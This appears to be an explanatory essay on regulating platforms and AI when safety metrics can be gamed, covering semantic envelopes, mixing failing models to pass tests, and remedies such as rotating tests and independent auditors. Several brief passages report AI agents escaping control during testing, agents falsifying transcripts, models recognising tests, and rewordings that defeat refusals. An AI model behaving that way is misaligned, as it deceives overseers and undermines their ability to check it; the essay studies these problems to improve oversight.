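Fuel consumption is a physical quantity that a device can record. Harm on online platforms is harder to measure because software has to classify each post as harmful or not, and the platform may be able to change the classifications without changing the harm. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test the systems that recommend posts and videos. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, ask when such a metric can still guarantee that users see less harmful material.

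Suppose a platform makes 100 recommendations of a harmful post that exists in two equivalent versions, perhaps with different captions. The detection software scores one version 0.9 for harmfulness and the other 0.2, and the metric adds up the scores.

| | Platform shows version one | Platform shows version two |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Metric that scores each version | 90 | 20 |
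| Metric that uses the higher score for both | 90 | 90 |

Switching versions lets the platform cut the ordinary metric by more than three quarters, but users see just as much harm. If the regulator gives every version the highest score in its group of equivalent versions, the platform gains nothing by switching. Burnat and Davidson call this repair the semantic envelope. They prove that, of all repairs that treat equivalent versions alike and never lower a score, it raises scores the least.

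The repaired metric also limits how much harm can be present:

*H* ≤ *M* ÷ *α* + *η*

*H* is the true share of recommendations that are harmful, and *M* is the average repaired score. The regulator finds *α* by taking the highest score in each harmful group and picking the lowest of these. The term *η* allows for mistakes in grouping and labelling. If *M* is 0.20, *α* is 0.85 and *η* is 0.05, at most 28.5 percent of recommendations can be harmful, whichever versions the platform shows.

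Burnat and Davidson tested the idea on 500 invented catalogues of posts, assuming the platform would choose whatever earned the most within a limit of 0.20. When the metric scored each version separately, the platform could pass with only harmful recommendations. With the repair, the harmful share of recommendations averaged 11.6 percent. They designed the catalogues so that every harmful post had a low-scoring version that was slightly more profitable. The results therefore show that the trick can work, but not how often platforms use it.

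The guarantee holds only if the regulator publishes the groups in advance and the versions in each group are equally harmful, apart from the errors that *η* covers. An average error rate is not enough to set *η*, because a platform could concentrate on the few posts that reviewers had mislabelled. The software must also recognise at least one version of every harmful post. If the highest score in some harmful group were only 0.05, the formula would give a limit of 400 percent, which rules out nothing. The guarantee does not cover new versions that the platform invents later, attacks on the detection software, or lobbying over the groups.

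Regulators could apply the same fix to chatbots. Stanovsky and colleagues found that rewording a request can turn a refusal into dangerous help, so a tester could group equivalent requests and record the worst response in each group. A model that refuses 19 of 20 versions of a request would score 95 percent on average but fail under this stricter rule. The stricter score is also closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

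### When two failing systems pass together

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study another way to pass a test without improving a model. They imagine a regulator that sees a system's results but not its internals. A company pays a fee to enter the market, and its results determine how much it can earn there. The ideal rule makes entry profitable for every company that meets the requirement and unprofitable for all others.

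They prove that such a rule exists only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. (The set of failing results must also include its boundary, a technical condition.) The table shows that the mixture condition does not hold when a chatbot must refuse at least 90 percent of harmful requests and answer at least 90 percent of harmless ones.

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Passes? |
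|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 85% | No |
| B | 85% | 100% | No |
| Random choice between A and B for each request | 92.5% | 92.5% | Yes |

The company passes without improving either model. If the regulator rejects every result that a mixture could produce to stop this, it will also reject a legitimate single model that scores 92.5 percent on both tests. Singh and colleagues conclude that a regulator may be unable to enforce a checklist perfectly even when it could enforce each item alone. Requiring a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users can cause the same problem.

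Setting a threshold for the average score prevents companies from evading the rule by mixing. If the chatbot's two scores had to average at least 95 percent, A, B and the mixture would all score 92.5 and fail, so mixing would gain nothing. But a company could then make up for a poor score on dangerous requests with a good score on harmless ones. Regulators therefore have to choose between a rule that companies cannot evade by mixing and one that protects each goal separately.

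Mixing may not count as evasion, since the company's customers do get a service that meets both marks on average. It is mainly a problem if the regulator wants to keep particular models off the market. The theory also assumes that companies know how good their systems are and enter only if they expect to profit. Most importantly, it assumes that the results the regulator sees come from the same behaviour that users will get. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks that assumption, whatever the mathematical form of the rule.

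### Six remedies compared

The table compares six ways to keep a safety measure tied to the danger. The evidence comes mostly from outside AI.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Cost in legibility | Main obstacle in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome checks | Fuel monitors in European cars | Officials have to wait, then compare two figures | Disasters are too rare to count |
| Unannounced or rotating tests | Repeat readings in Gujarat | Scores from different tests are hard to compare | The model may recognise a test |
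| Auditors the company does not choose | The Gujarat experiment | Almost none | Few qualified auditors, and often no correct answer to check them against |
| Several measures, with a pass mark for each | JPMorgan's second risk estimate | No single ranking | The measures may share a blind spot |
| Expiry dates | Europe's old car test, which had a growing gap for 15 years | Breaks in the record | A better test may not be ready |
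| Self-correcting oversight | The EU's duty to monitor its car test | Companies know less about future rules | It needs outcome data that AI mostly lacks |

### Outcome checks

Comparing a measure with recorded harm is the most direct remedy, and Europe's fuel monitors show how well it can work. Millions of cars burn fuel every day, and the monitors record how much without anyone having to admit a failure. Carmakers must prove the monitors are accurate before they can sell the car.

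The worst harms from AI are different because they may never have happened before. The table shows how likely ten years without a catastrophe would be if each year had the same, independent chance of one.

| True chance of a catastrophe each year | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |

The second risk is ten times the first, but both would probably produce a clean record. Ten clean years rule out only a yearly risk above about 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A regulator cannot wait long enough to learn which risk is the real one, particularly when developers replace their models every few months.

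Officials could instead count smaller failures, which are more common than catastrophes. OpenAI's internal count of agents that escaped its control during testing is an example. Such a count helps predict catastrophes only if the smaller failures share causes with them. Fewer escaped agents might well mean that a model is less likely to do serious damage on its own, but would be little evidence of whether people can use it to build a weapon.

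The records would also have to be reliable. Incident reports depend on what staff notice and choose to report, while automatic logs, like fuel monitors, do not. But METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, so developers would need to keep these logs where neither agents nor staff could edit them.

### Unannounced and rotating tests

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment for the day, but the colleges made their repeat visits without warning. There is tentative evidence that the threat of a repeat visit changed auditors' behaviour by itself. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not previously expected any checks.

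AI testers have another reason to change their questions. The Issues in Science and Technology essay notes that OpenAI found questions from several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. A model can do well on such questions because it has seen them before, and the score does not show how much it relied on memory.

Changing the questions makes scores harder to interpret. If a model scores 90 percent one year and its successor scores 85 percent on new questions, the new questions may just be harder. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping a few secret questions the same each time. Keeping questions secret also makes it harder for a company that fails to challenge the test.

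Secret test questions may not stay secret either. If a tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them, so the tester may be able to use each question only once. Even when the developer doesn't expect a test, the model may detect it. Reviewing a random sample of real conversations and tasks would largely avoid both problems, but it would require strict privacy rules and would reveal only what people had already tried.

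Another approach is to check systems continuously, which prevents companies from tidying up for an inspection but does not make a poor measure more valid. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (Kunz, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn written security rules into checks that software can run at any time. The description of each check includes the rule's purpose, but the software does not measure whether that purpose is met. For example, software can confirm every hour that a company encrypts its files without detecting whether an employee has copied the password.

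### Auditors the company does not choose

This remedy has the best evidence because the Gujarat experiment measured its effect on pollution itself. It also keeps the reports almost as easy to read, since officials receive the same report in the same format. It mainly requires money and political effort. Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market where someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of its 2002 accounting reforms.

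For AI, a regulator could charge developers a fee and assign auditors from an approved list. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels would show readers how much an auditor had been able to see, and central assignment would give the auditor less reason to overlook what it saw. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms for a few hundred plants, but few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and some depend on developers for access or free use of models. Learning how a developer works takes time, so assignments lasting several years would make more sense than a new auditor every year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

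Random assignment would need to be combined with something like the colleges' repeat readings. Another team can rerun a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests to check the auditor's figure. But if an auditor concludes that a model has no hidden objective, nobody has an instrument that gives the true answer, so even an honest, independent auditor could be wrong.

### Several measures at once

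A developer that must pass several tests separately cannot offset a dangerous weakness in one with a high score in another. The Issues in Science and Technology essay recommends measures that limit each other. For hiring software, these might be accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stable results across different sets of applicants. The essay also praises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for dividing AI monitoring into six categories, including security, human factors and large-scale effects, without combining them into one score.

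JPMorgan's experience in 2012 supports using a second measure. As the bank's portfolio grew, another risk estimate rose while VaR hardly moved. But staff disputed the higher figure instead of acting on it. When measures disagree, someone needs the authority to stop and find out why, which is part of what bank regulators meant by effective challenge.

Using more tests causes more false alarms, and readers lose the convenience of a single ranking. If a safe model has an independent 5 percent chance of failing each of ten tests, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. Officials may respond by lowering the pass marks, which makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass.

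Adding more measures helps little if they share a flaw, such as safety benchmarks whose scores all rise with general ability. Pairing tests that reward opposite behaviors, such as refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones, is more useful. Singh and colleagues' result shows that a company may still be able to pass both tests by mixing models, but the regulator could make that harder by testing each model separately.

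### Expiry dates

A measure with an expiry date lapses unless someone shows that it still works. The Issues in Science and Technology essay recommends one for every major AI evaluation framework, mainly because a failing measure can otherwise stay in place. The gap between results from Europe's old car test and performance on the road grew for 15 years, and a compulsory review every few years could have forced officials to confront it earlier. None of the research described here tests whether expiry dates improve safety.

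Replacing a test makes earlier and later results harder to compare. Officials comparing European car emissions from before and after 2017 cannot assume that the old and new tests would give the same car the same carbon dioxide figure. Companies can also game the changeover, as Transport & Environment warned.

AI safety measures probably need to expire sooner than car tests, because models change much faster than cars. But if a measure expires too soon, testers may not have time to find out whether it works. Expiry also carries a political risk, because if a requirement simply lapses, companies that dislike it can escape it by delaying its replacement. It would be safer to keep the old requirement in force, or apply a stricter temporary one, until officials approve a new test. Companies would then have a reason to help finish the new test.

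### Oversight that corrects itself

In their Issues in Science and Technology essay, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco want an institution whose main job is to check the measures themselves. They borrow the idea of double-loop learning from the management theorist Chris Argyris. When a benchmark stops working, single-loop learning means replacing it with a harder one. Double-loop learning also means asking why officials trusted the old one and whether the same mistake affects the rest of the system.

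The proposed institution would watch for sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, test questions in training data, and scores that improve while real results do not. It would use several evaluators with different incentives, so that no company or agency could easily influence them all. The proposal compares AI testing to the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing equipment was badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

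They cite a small working example from the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks makers of AI medical devices to say in advance how they may change a device and how they will test each change. Europe's car rules are a closer match, because they require officials to check whether the official measure still reflects real driving. Those rules also show that finding a fault is easier than correcting it. The EU ordered the monitoring in 2019, but the general adjustment for a growing gap between the measure and real driving would not begin until 2030.

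The essay's claim that every metric inevitably decays under enough pressure is too strong. The gap for combustion cars grew by only one percentage point between 2021 and 2023, and companies cannot game the semantic envelope by switching versions within its groups, provided its assumptions hold. Measures decay at different rates, so a regulator should spend most of its effort on those that companies can easily change without reducing harm.

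The paper also proposes that rules specify how people make decisions and what counts as evidence, and rely less on fixed targets. This makes oversight more flexible but harder to read, and a company may not know what the next review will require. It could also lead back to box-ticking. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank spent much of their time on governance and procedures while losses on its bonds grew. A review of whether a measure works therefore needs a test that could show the measure failing, as a road test could for the car figures.

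For catastrophic harms, regulators cannot get that result by counting disasters, and the authors acknowledge that existing institutions cannot yet do this work. But regulators can test the inspectors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes the thing an inspector is supposed to measure and checks whether the inspector reports the change. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer to build a dangerous flaw into a model it will never release, then mix that model with ordinary ones and send them all to the auditors.

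If the auditors found only three of ten planted flaws, the regulator would know to give little weight to their clean reports. Finding all ten would be less conclusive, because a flaw that engineers build on purpose may be easier to find than one that develops during training. The regulator would have to keep changing the flaws, and ideally have a different group design them, so that auditors did not learn to recognise the exercise.
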